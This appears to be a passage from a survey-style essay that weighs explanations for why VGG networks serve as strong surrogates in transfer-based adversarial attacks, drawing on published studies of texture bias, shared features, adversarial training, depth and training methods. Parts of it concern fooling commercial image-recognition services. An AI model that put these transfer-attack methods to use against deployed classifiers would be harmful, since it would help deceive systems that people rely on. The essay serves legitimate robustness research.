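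## The view that VGG relies on textures other networks share

A classifier can recognize an elephant by its wrinkled grey skin as well as its outline. Most ImageNet networks rely heavily on such textures, and VGG may rely on them even more than the others. On this view, a perturbation made on VGG disrupts textures that other networks also use, so it fools them too.

The view combines three separate claims:

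- VGG has a texture bias, so when texture and shape point to different classes, it usually goes with the texture.
- VGG's features are shared, meaning that other networks respond to the same patterns.
- VGG's features are non-robust, meaning that a small perturbation can reverse them.

A feature can be a texture, shared between networks, or non-robust without being the other two. A zebra's stripes are a texture, but if the light and dark stripes differ by 200 pixel levels, a perturbation budget of 16 levels can only reduce the difference to 168. The same budget can reverse a faint grain whose light and dark pixels differ by 10 levels, but that grain may matter to only one network. A perturbation transfers if it changes features that are both shared and non-robust, whether or not they are textures. This would explain VGG's lead only if its non-robust features were more widely shared than a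 ResNet's.

### Measuring texture bias

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, measured texture bias with images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. They started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 everyday classes such as cat, bottle and elephant, and kept only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another, to give the objects the wrong textures. One of the 1,280 resulting images shows a cat with elephant skin.

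An answer counts as a shape decision if it names the object's class and as a texture decision if it names the texture's class. The percentages exclude all other answers. The last column of the table shows the mean transfer rates that Liu and colleagues found with their optimization-based attack.

| | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Transfer rate as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% | 84.8% |
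| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% | 79.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% | not tested |
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% | |

VGG-16 has the strongest texture bias, and the three networks that appear in both studies rank in the same order on texture bias and transfer. The order is also the same under Liu and colleagues' two one-step attacks. However, two rankings of three networks would match by chance one time in six, and ResNet-50's texture share is only five percentage points below VGG-16's.

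AlexNet fits this view less well. It has by far the weakest texture bias, so on this view it should be the worst surrogate of the four. Su and colleagues found that attacks made on both VGGs transferred better than those made on AlexNet, but in the 2025 comparison of 14 attacks, AlexNet was the best surrogate for eight of them.

The test may also favour texture decisions in VGG-16. The style-transfer method used to make the images normally uses VGG-19 to measure texture, and VGG-16 is nearly the same network, so it may detect the transferred textures especially well. The size of this effect is hard to guess because the method also uses VGG-19 to preserve the object's shape.

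Other results from Geirhos and colleagues help explain why networks might rely on the same textures. They tested a modified ResNet-50 that processes the image only in patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. The correct ImageNet label was among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. So local patterns alone predict ImageNet labels fairly well, and any network trained on ImageNet can learn them.

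Changing only the training data can also change the bias. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with each photograph redrawn in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, and the network's share of shape decisions rose from 22% to 81%.

One could test the texture claim by making perturbations on a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and on copies of both trained on Stylized-ImageNet. If texture bias makes a network a strong surrogate, perturbations from the ImageNet-trained networks should transfer better, and VGG's lead over ResNet should shrink when both rely on shape. The results would need careful interpretation, because networks trained on different images could differ in more than texture bias. One could also measure the texture bias of VGG-BN, which is usually a weaker surrogate than plain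 VGG. If both have the same texture bias, it cannot explain why plain VGG is the stronger surrogate.

### Learning from another network's perturbations

The best-known evidence that networks share non-robust features comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They built a training set in which the labels look wrong to a person:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
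2. They assigned each training image the class after its own in the list of ten, so that every dog, for example, became a "frog".
3. They perturbed the image until the ResNet-50 also gave it the new label. The perturbation's Euclidean length was at most 0.5 with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which is a typical change of about 2.3 out of 255 per pixel value.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the perturbed images and new labels, then tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

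The new network labelled 43.7% of the test images correctly, well above the 10% expected by chance. A network that had learned from the visible objects would have called dogs frogs and got almost every test image wrong. Only the perturbations in the training set contained features that pointed to the right class, so these features must be real patterns that also help to classify ordinary images. When the new labels were random, so that the visible objects gave no useful information, accuracy rose to 63.3%.

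A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues made a similar training set using an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which small perturbations rarely fool. The network trained on that set labelled only 5.8% of ordinary test images correctly and gave 65.5% the shifted label, because it had learned to match the visible objects with their shifted labels.

To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the set with shifted labels made using the ordinary ResNet-50. They compared each architecture's test accuracy with the share of the ResNet-50's adversarial images that fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. Architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also easier to fool. This fits the idea that perturbations transfer because networks learn similar non-robust features.

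VGG-16 is at the low end of this plot, well behind the other architectures. It learns relatively little from the ResNet-50's perturbations, and they fool it less often. This may not contradict the idea that VGG relies on widely shared features, because the experiment tests VGG-16 as a target, whereas the question here is how well it works as a surrogate.

A small example shows how VGG could be at the low end of the plot and still be the better surrogate. Suppose each network adds up a number of equally strong features, and each feature responds to its own independent direction in the image. VGG uses 10 features. A ResNet and a DenseNet use 40 each, including all 10 of VGG's, and have 15 in common. The cosine between two networks' gradients is the number of features they share, divided by the square root of the product of their totals:

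$$\cos(\text{VGG}, \text{DenseNet}) = \frac{10}{\sqrt{10 \cdot 40}} = 0.5, \qquad \cos(\text{ResNet}, \text{DenseNet}) = \frac{15}{\sqrt{40 \cdot 40}} = 0.375$$

For a perturbation of a given length, VGG is a better surrogate than the ResNet against the DenseNet because its perturbation uses only features that the DenseNet also has. Yet the ResNet's perturbations contain 15 features that the DenseNet can learn and only 10 that VGG can, so VGG would do worse than the DenseNet in the relabelling experiment. VGG's advantage as a surrogate would disappear if the ResNet and the DenseNet shared 20 features or more.

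VGG could therefore have fewer non-robust features than other networks but share more of them with those networks. One could test this by reversing the experiment, making the perturbations on plain VGG-16 and training the other architectures on them. If VGG's features are unusually common in other networks, a DenseNet should learn more from VGG-16's perturbations than from the ResNet-50's.

The relabelling experiment also doesn't show that the features are textures. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns that people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained networks on relabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues did, but tested them on images built so that only robust features predicted the label. The networks did better than chance, which they should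 not have done if the non-robust features were unrelated to the robust ones.

With random labels on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 reached 21% to 39% accuracy on such images, where chance is 10%. Traces of robust features in the training set could explain some of this accuracy, so a second test used shifted labels, which should push accuracy below chance if the network has learned any robust features. Accuracy was still 11% to 14% on most versions of the test images. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%, it was 22% to 25%. At least some non-robust features therefore seem to be linked to recognizable parts of objects. A perturbation could disrupt a feature that many networks share even if that feature is not a texture in Geirhos and colleagues' sense.

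### Evidence from style transfer

VGG is also unusually good at style transfer, which has led some researchers to look for a common cause. The usual method adjusts an image until its activations in a pretrained network match those of one picture for content and another for style. It measures style with the Gram matrix of a layer:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

Here $F_{ik}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $k$. An entry $G_{ij}$ is large when channels $i$ and $j$ tend to be active at the same positions, wherever those are in the image. The matrix therefore records texture but not layout. Matching Gram matrices from a VGG gives convincing brushstrokes and colours, while doing the same with a ResNet gives much poorer results.

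Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, connected this to VGG-16's position in Ilyas and colleagues' plot. If VGG picks up fewer non-robust features, an image that matches its activations should look more sensible to a person. Nakano tested the idea by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an ordinary VGG-19. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 did much better than the ordinary one and came close to VGG-19, though with slightly more noise and more artefacts. The comparison was informal because Nakano tried several settings and picked the best output for each network by eye.

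This shows that adversarial training improves style transfer with a ResNet, but not that VGG does well because it is robust. Nakano pointed out that earlier studies had found VGG only slightly more robust than ResNets and less robust than AlexNet, which was not known for good style transfer.

In their published reply to Nakano, Ilyas and colleagues reported that AlexNet does work if one uses its early layers. They also measured the robustness of single layers, since style transfer depends mostly on the early ones. For a layer $f$, they compared the largest change that a small perturbation can cause with the typical distance between two different images:

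$$R(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[\max_{x'} \lVert f(x') - f(x_1)\rVert_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1, x_2}\big[\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2)\rVert_2\big]}$$

The maximum covers all images $x'$ within a small distance of $x_1$, and a lower value means a more robust layer. The first few layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but their later layers were not.

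Robust early layers may be relevant to transfer attacks because they might force an attacker to use patterns that are not specific to the surrogate. VGG-16 and AlexNet both have robust early layers, and each has been the best surrogate in at least one study. They share these traits even though VGG-16 had the strongest texture bias and AlexNet the weakest of the four networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested. But an ordinary attack follows the gradient of the final output, which also depends on the later, less robust layers. No result here shows that robust early layers improve transfer.

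Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, offer a different explanation for VGG's success, based on skip connections. They measured how evenly activations are spread within a layer, using normalized entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Here $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ are the values being compared. Four equal values have an entropy of 1, while the values 10, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of about 0.003. In the deeper layers of a ResNet, a few large activations dominate and the entropy is low. VGG's activations are spread much more evenly. When a few peaks dominate the Gram matrix, style transfer reproduces those peaks and neglects the rest of the style.

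In a standard residual block, the skip connection carries forward activations that are zero or positive. Once an activation is large, only a large negative output from the convolutions can reduce it, so peaks tend to grow from block to block. To test this, Wang, Li and Vasconcelos removed the skip connections from a ResNet-50 with random weights, which brought its style transfer close to that of a VGG with random weights. Making the network more like VGG in other ways, such as adding max-pooling, helped a little more. Restoring the skip connections eliminated the improvement.

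They also smoothed the activations of ordinary ResNets with a softmax before comparing them, which greatly improved the results. *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing* (2024) retests this method with VGG-19 as the baseline and shows cases where it fails.

The experiments with random weights weaken style transfer as evidence about attacks. A VGG with random weights can still transfer style well, so this ability is weak evidence of which features a trained VGG has learned. Whether an attack transfers between classifiers depends on what both networks have learned. There is no reason to expect a perturbation made on a network with random weights to move an image towards a wrong class on a trained one. Peaked activations could still affect feature-level attacks, but Wang, Li and Vasconcelos did not test any attacks.

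### Surrogates that rely less on texture

The main objection to the texture view is that networks trained on adversarial images are often better surrogates than ordinary networks, even though they appear to rely less on texture.

*Defense That Attacks* compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four small networks: DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and a small vision transformer. The adversarial training used a perturbation budget of 2, and the attack used a budget of 16, with momentum and with gradients averaged over darkened copies of each image. The targets were eight larger networks, also in both versions. The table shows the average share of 2,000 images that the target still classified correctly, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

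| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained surrogates were better by about 6 percentage points against ordinary targets, the relevant ones for most VGG comparisons, and by 35 points against adversarially trained targets.

The study used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, to see what the networks relied on. For a photograph of an ostrich, the ordinary DenseNet-121 relied on the texture of the feathers and on patches of background, while the adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs. The study concludes that attention to fine texture makes a perturbation specific to its surrogate, which is the opposite of the texture view. But the evidence is a few example images, and the study did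 not measure texture bias with the cue-conflict test of Geirhos and colleagues.

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) varied the amount of adversarial training in their surrogates, which were ResNet-50s trained to resist perturbations up to a given Euclidean length, from 0 (ordinary training) to 5. They ran a targeted attack with the logit loss for 300 steps on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 16. The table shows how often the target network gave the chosen label. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

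| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Trained up to length 0.1 | Trained up to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A length of 0.1 is tiny, equal to a typical change of about 0.07 out of 255 per pixel value, but adversarial training at this length nearly doubled the success rate against VGG-16. This was about the best length for every convolutional target, while the best length for the transformers was larger. Transfer declined when the length was increased further. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust network does not use many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks use, so its perturbations leave those features unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found a similar peak in their untargeted attacks.

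A defender of the view can reply that attacks transfer through shared features, whether or not those features are textures. A little adversarial training would remove features specific to the surrogate and keep the common ones, while too much would remove common ones too. Even without adversarial training, VGG might be a strong surrogate for the same reason as a slightly robust ResNet. *Defense That Attacks* describes a possible parallel in EfficientNet-B0, which uses more of the image than other ordinary networks and is often a good surrogate.

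This reply fits the results, but texture is no longer part of the explanation. The reply also requires a measure of how widely other networks share VGG's features that is independent of the transfer rates those features are supposed to explain.

### How much do ordinary networks share?

Springer and colleagues provide such a measure, though they applied it only to ResNet-50 surrogates. They perturbed one image, within a budget of 16, until its activations in the surrogate's second-to-last layer were as close as possible to those of a second, unrelated image. They then fed the perturbed image and the second image to another network and computed the cosine between the activations they produced. A high cosine means the perturbation changed features that the other network uses in the same way.

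Across 9,900 pairs of images, the cosine in VGG-16 was 0.33 with the ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. It rose to 0.53 with the ResNet-50 trained up to a length of 0.1, and fell back to 0.33 with the one trained up to a length of 5. All 12 networks tested showed the same rise and fall. Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks may share few features, and that even a successful transfer attack may depend on a small number of especially vulnerable features.

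The cosines are useful only for comparing surrogates on the same target. CLIP, for example, had a cosine of 0.53 with the ordinary surrogate, but the targeted attack succeeded on only 0.4% of images.

If most ordinary networks share few features, the view holds only if VGG is an exception. The closest evidence comes from Benz and colleagues, who ran a similar test on versions of VGG-16 and found that plain VGG's features carried over better than VGG-BN's. But they tested only VGGs, so their results don't show how VGG compares with a ResNet.

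### The "generic features" explanation

The most recent version of the idea appears in the 2026 Latent Transfer Attack paper, in which VGG-16 was the best of three surrogates. Shaar and colleagues write that this probably reflects "simpler, more generic feature representations" in VGG. They did not test this explanation. They used only ResNet-50 as the surrogate in their experiments on the attack's components, and did not measure which features the three surrogates share with the targets. The images made with VGG-16 were also more heavily distorted, which may account for most of its lead.

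VGG-16 usually trails ResNet-152 against transformers under the existing attacks in the same paper. If its features were generic enough to explain its lead under the new attack, it would probably lead under those attacks too. VGG's features may be widely shared with other convolutional networks but not with transformers.

Results from the Latent Transfer Attack also give little support to the texture version of the view. VGG-16 reached its highest transfer rates under this attack. Shaar and colleagues analysed the perturbations on 100 images and found that the attack mostly makes broad, smooth changes, whereas the existing attacks add more fine, texture-like noise.

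One could test the "generic features" explanation by repeating Springer and colleagues' activation-matching experiment with plain VGG-16 and an ordinary ResNet-50 as surrogates, on targets including DenseNets, Inception networks and transformers. If VGG's features are more generic, the cosine similarities should be higher with VGG-16 than with ResNet-50, at least on the convolutional targets.

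## The view that depth, accuracy and training matter more than design

The explanations so far credit VGG's design or the features it learns. But VGG networks are also shallow and only moderately accurate by the standards of later families, and they were trained differently. If those properties make VGG a strong surrogate, any network that shares them should do about as well, whatever its design.

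### Depth and number of parameters

Wu, Zhu and colleagues, who found VGG-BN to be the weakest of three families, also tested depth directly by comparing fully connected networks with zero, two, four and eight hidden layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used FGSM with a budget of 40. Deeper surrogates did worse against every target. Against the network with two hidden layers, attacks from the surrogate with no hidden layers succeeded 62.9% of the time, compared with 43.1% from the one with four and 29.2% from the one with eight.

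The paper lists a test accuracy above 98% for all four networks. That is hard to believe for the network with no hidden layers, because it is a linear classifier, and linear classifiers usually reach about 92% on MNIST. This network was the best surrogate of the four, and it was probably also the least accurate.

On CIFAR-10, deeper ResNets were weaker surrogates for attacking a DenseNet. Adversarial images made with ResNet-20 fooled the DenseNet 71.6% of the time, compared with 65.8% for ResNet-44 and 40.3% for ResNet-56. But when the target was ResNet-20, ResNet-56 did slightly better than ResNet-44 (66.2% versus 65.4%).

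For ImageNet, the team used many networks as surrogates to attack VGG-19-BN and plotted each surrogate's success rate against its error and number of parameters. The best surrogates had low error and few parameters. The plot leaves out VGG-type surrogates because their similarity to the target would have raised their success rates.

Plain VGG does not fit this rule. VGG-16 has few layers, but it has more than five times as many parameters as ResNet-50 (138 million) and is less accurate, so it should be a poor surrogate. In most of the early comparisons, VGG-BN was a poor surrogate but plain VGG was not, even though the two have the same depth and almost the same number of parameters. VGG-16 is a small network if the fully connected layers are left out, with about 14 million parameters, but so is VGG-BN, so size still does not explain the difference.

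Some results in the same paper favour deeper surrogates. With 100 steps of I-FGSM, VGG-19-BN beat VGG-13-BN against all three ResNet and DenseNet targets. ResNet-152 did worse than ResNet-34 against VGG-13-BN (47.7% versus 53.8%) but slightly better against DenseNet-121.

### A shallow ResNet behaves like VGG

Newer attacks show a clearer pattern. *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 as surrogates under six attacks that average gradients over transformed copies of the image. The budget was 16, with ten steps and 21 copies per step. The paper's own attack, FRO, stretches parts of each copy and tilts it in perspective. An earlier attack, SID, varies the copies' size and position.

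| Target | FRO: ResNet-18 | FRO: ResNet-101 | SID: ResNet-18 | SID: ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 99.6% | 94.2% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 96.3% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 89.1% |
| Inception-v4 | 96.8% | 91.8% | 92.3% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.6% | 92.0% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 94.1% | 91.5% | 87.3% | 91.2% |
| Visformer | 89.9% | 87.3% | 74.9% | 86.7% |
| Swin | 90.0% | 86.5% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
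| CaiT | 78.9% | 80.7% | 56.4% | 80.6% |
| PiT | 76.4% | 81.6% | 59.4% | 81.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.1% | 71.6% | 46.4% | 71.3% |

ResNet-18 is a better surrogate than ResNet-101 for seven of the ten targets under FRO, but for only three under SID. Under all six attacks, ResNet-18 is better against DenseNet-121 and the two Inception networks, while ResNet-101 is better against ViT-B/16, PiT and CaiT, which are all transformers.

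VGG-16's results are similar to ResNet-18's. In the tests by Shaar and colleagues, VGG-16 usually beat ResNet-152 against convolutional targets and lost to it against transformers. This similarity is the best evidence that depth contributes to VGG's results, because ResNet-18, which has skip connections and batch normalization, shares little with VGG except being shallow.

Depth cannot be the whole explanation, though. DenseNet-121 is much deeper than ResNet-18, yet under FRO it was the better surrogate on eight of their nine shared targets, mostly by small margins. In the 2016 comparison by Liu, Chen and colleagues, ResNet-152 ranked above ResNet-50 under every attack, and the deepest DenseNet was the best surrogate in the Skip Gradient Method experiments.

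### Commercial image-recognition services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao and colleagues tested how a surrogate's depth affects transfer attacks on services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu, whose networks are not public. They used nine attacks to perturb 200 images from ten ImageNet classes.

The services return several labels with confidence scores, and the labels differ from ImageNet's. A photograph of a baseball might come back as "sports". So the team listed the acceptable labels for each class by hand, and counted an attack as successful if none of them scored above a threshold, which was 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for the other two.

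They then fitted a linear model in which the service, the attack and the surrogate's depth each add a fixed amount to the success rate. Compared with VGG-11, VGG-16 added 7.8 percentage points, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 made a difference of less than 0.1. For FGSM against Google's service, the model predicts

$$0.171 + 0.202 + 0.078 = 0.451$$

with VGG-16 as the surrogate, and 0.372 with VGG-19.

Mao and colleagues conclude that a surrogate of medium depth is best. But networks with 13 and 19 layers give the same result, and it would be odd if going from 13 to 16 layers helped a great deal and adding three more undid the gain. The experiment used one pretrained network of each depth, so VGG-16's lead may come from that particular set of weights. The standard error of 1.3 points reflects variation between attacks and services, but not between training runs.

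The ResNet results gave little support for an ideal depth either. ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 were within 0.2 points of each other against the services. ResNet-34 was the best of the three only against a VGG-16 that the team ran itself.

The team also compared VGG-16 with ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, and none of the three was consistently the best. Su and colleagues, by contrast, found that VGGs were the best surrogates under every attack. The services may not be very sensitive to the choice of surrogate, however, since attacks that used no gradients also fooled them. In these attacks, the team moved every pixel value up or down at random by 0.1, or about 26 on the usual 0–255 scale, and redrew the noise until it fooled the surrogate. The resulting images fooled Google's service 39.1% of the time and Amazon's 16.5%.

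### How accurate a surrogate needs to be

A surrogate must have learned roughly the same classes as the target. Wu, Zhu and colleagues argue that accurate networks all approximate the true boundaries between classes, so their boundaries must be similar. An inaccurate network's boundaries must be in different places. If the surrogate has accuracy $a$ and the target has accuracy $b$, both are right on at least this share of images:

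$$a + b - 1$$

The DenseNet in their CIFAR-10 experiment had an accuracy of 94.2%. Given their accuracies, it must agree with ResNet-20 (92.4%) on at least 86.6% of images and with LeNet (76.9%) on at least 71.1%. FGSM images generated on ResNet-20 fooled the DenseNet 71.6% of the time, compared with 28.7% for those generated on LeNet. Five steps of I-FGSM raised ResNet-20's rate to 85.9% but LeNet's only to 30.6%, presumably because the extra steps on LeNet followed decision boundaries that the DenseNet does not share.

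Very simple networks can fail at the classification task itself. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* recommended simple surrogates, but the most complex one it tested had two layers. Mao and colleagues found that this network reached only about 15% accuracy on their ten classes, where guessing gives 10%.

More accuracy seems to matter much less above some level. The guaranteed agreement with a DenseNet that has 75% accuracy on ImageNet is only slightly higher for ResNet-50 (about 51%) than for VGG-19 (about 46%). The guarantee also covers only ordinary images, and two networks that agree on all of them can still respond differently to a perturbation.

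In the cloud study, pretraining on all of ImageNet made the ResNets about five percentage points more accurate. Their untargeted success rate fell by 1.8 points, but the share of images for which the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate rose by 2.0 points. Mao and colleagues suggest that accuracy helps in finding the direction towards a particular class, while an untargeted attack depends more on where the nearest decision boundary lies.

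VGG's moderate accuracy therefore does not hurt it much as a surrogate, but does not seem to help either, since an equally accurate MobileNet was a weaker surrogate in the 18-network comparison.

### The optimizer

Ravikumar and colleagues trained each of three networks ten times with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and ten times with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Their main comparison changes the optimizer of the surrogate and the target together. The table below adds their tests in which the two optimizers differ, so that each row keeps the target fixed. It shows what share of the CIFAR-10 PGD images that fooled the surrogate also fooled the target.

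| Network | Target trained with | SGD surrogate | Adam surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SGD | 89.9% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adam | 91.6% | 98.2% |
| VGG-11-BN | SGD | 83.0% | 50.4% |
| VGG-11-BN | Adam | 62.1% | 49.1% |
| Plain VGG-11 | SGD | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| Plain VGG-11 | Adam | 77.5% | 51.8% |

Training with Adam instead of SGD makes ResNet-18 a slightly better surrogate and VGG-11-BN a much worse one. Plain VGG-11 is also a better surrogate when trained with SGD, by about 49% to 22% in the fifth row and 72% to 20% in the last, if attacks that fail on the surrogate are counted as failures against the target. The reported rates look mixed for plain VGG-11 only because they leave out these attacks, which were common on the Adam-trained models.

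With the C&W attack at a margin of 30, however, SGD-trained surrogates transferred far better than Adam-trained ones for all three networks. For copies of ResNet-18, the transfer rate was 83% with SGD and 25% with Adam. But C&W doesn't limit perturbations to a fixed size, and their average Euclidean length was 0.99 on the SGD-trained ResNets and 0.27 on the Adam-trained ones. Much of the difference in transfer probably comes from this difference in size.

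The optimizer can change a surrogate's transfer rate by more than 30 points, which is as large as many of the reported gaps between families. But the optimizer is unlikely to explain VGG's lead over ResNets in the ImageNet studies, because the original recipes for both families used SGD with momentum. The initial learning rate is a better candidate. It was ten times higher for ResNet, and Benz and colleagues found that a higher rate slightly lowers local gradient similarity by the end of training.

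### Early stopping and flat minima

The number of epochs, or passes through the training data, also affects transfer. Benz and colleagues attacked five target models using a ResNet-18 saved at different points in its training. Transfer rose sharply in the first epochs and then declined gradually, although accuracy normally keeps improving. They attribute this to the network learning robust features first, so that these make up a larger share of what it has learned if training stops early.

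Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, tested that explanation with ResNet-50s trained on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one with mostly robust features and one with mostly non-robust features. Both networks transferred best partway through training. If the explanation were right, transfer would have declined with training on the first version and kept rising on the second. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 and stopped early was the best surrogate against both kinds of target.

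They found a closer link with the learning rate, which they divided by ten after epochs 50 and 100. Transfer peaked between epochs 51 and 55 for all nine targets. When they moved the first cut to epoch 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with it, and with a constant learning rate there was no peak.

The loss also became flatter with respect to the network's weights at each cut. The section on smooth gradients instead concerns flatness with respect to the image's pixels. Small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss at a flat minimum but raise it a lot at a sharp one. Gubri and colleagues measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. This eigenvalue dropped after each cut, then slowly rose as transfer declined. They suggest that the network settles into a sharp minimum whose features are too specific to transfer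 well.

To test whether flatness is the cause, they trained surrogates with sharpness-aware minimization, which chooses weights $w$ to solve

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert e \rVert_2 \leq \rho} L(w + e)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss and $e$ is the worst change to the weights within a radius $\rho$. If the largest eigenvalue at a minimum is $\lambda$, this change adds about $\lambda\rho^2/2$ to the loss. With $\lambda = 10$, the increase is 0.0125 at the usual radius of 0.05 but 0.8 at a radius of 0.4, so a larger radius penalizes sharp minima much more heavily. A radius of 0.4 gave the best transfer, even though it lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

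The table gives mean success rates for ResNet-50 surrogates, with 50 steps of I-FGSM and a budget of 4.

| Training | CIFAR-10, nine targets | ImageNet, ten targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, complete | 57.4% | 17.7% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 71.0% | 19.8% |
| Sharpness-aware, radius 0.4 | 86.3% | 48.7% |

Flatness fits these results better than the order of learning does, although sharpness-aware training may also change the features in other ways. Early stopping adds 14 points on CIFAR-10 but only two on ImageNet, so a shorter training run is unlikely to explain much of VGG's lead on ImageNet. A flatter minimum could explain far more, since changing only the training method raised ResNet-50's success rate on ImageNet by 31 points. Whether VGGs end up in flatter minima than ResNets is unknown; the study used only ResNets as surrogates and used VGGs only as targets.

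### Comparisons that hold depth, accuracy or training fixed

Depth, accuracy and training can each affect how well attacks transfer, but they explain VGG's rank only if the gap between model families shrinks when all three are equal. A few of the experiments already described come close to testing this. The table leaves out targets from the VGG and ResNet families.

| Surrogates | Nearly equal | Still different | Mean transfer rates |
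|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16-BN and ResNet-18, ImageNet | depth, normalization, accuracy | parameters, skip connections | 15.0% and 42.5% |
| Plain VGG-16 and unnormalized ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | depth, normalization | parameters, skip connections | 68.8% and 69.9% |
| Plain VGG-19 and VGG-19-BN, ImageNet | depth, parameters, accuracy | normalization, perhaps learning rate | 58.5% and 42.8% |

The first row, from Wu, Zhu and colleagues, counts against depth as the main cause. The two networks have almost the same number of layers, yet ResNet-18 is a much better surrogate against DenseNets. In the last row, from Benz and colleagues, two VGGs of equal depth differ by 16 points. Their accuracy-matched comparison of VGG-19 and ResNet-50 without normalization is also evidence against the view, because the deeper network was the better surrogate.

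The gap disappears only in the CIFAR-10 row. This result fits the view that shallow networks make similar surrogates whatever their design, but only when their normalization is also the same.

Ravikumar and colleagues come closest to holding training fixed. They used the same learning-rate schedule for every network family and, with SGD, the same momentum and weight decay. VGGs were still among the best surrogates, at least on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so differences between published training recipes cannot be the only reason for VGG's advantage. But a shared recipe may suit some networks better than others. With SGD on CIFAR-10, plain VGG-11 reached 88.6% accuracy, while ResNet-18 reached 93.3%.

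For ImageNet, the closest match to plain VGG-16 would be a ResNet-18 without normalization. Benz and colleagues trained one, but their ImageNet transfer table includes only ResNet-50 and VGG-19 as surrogates.
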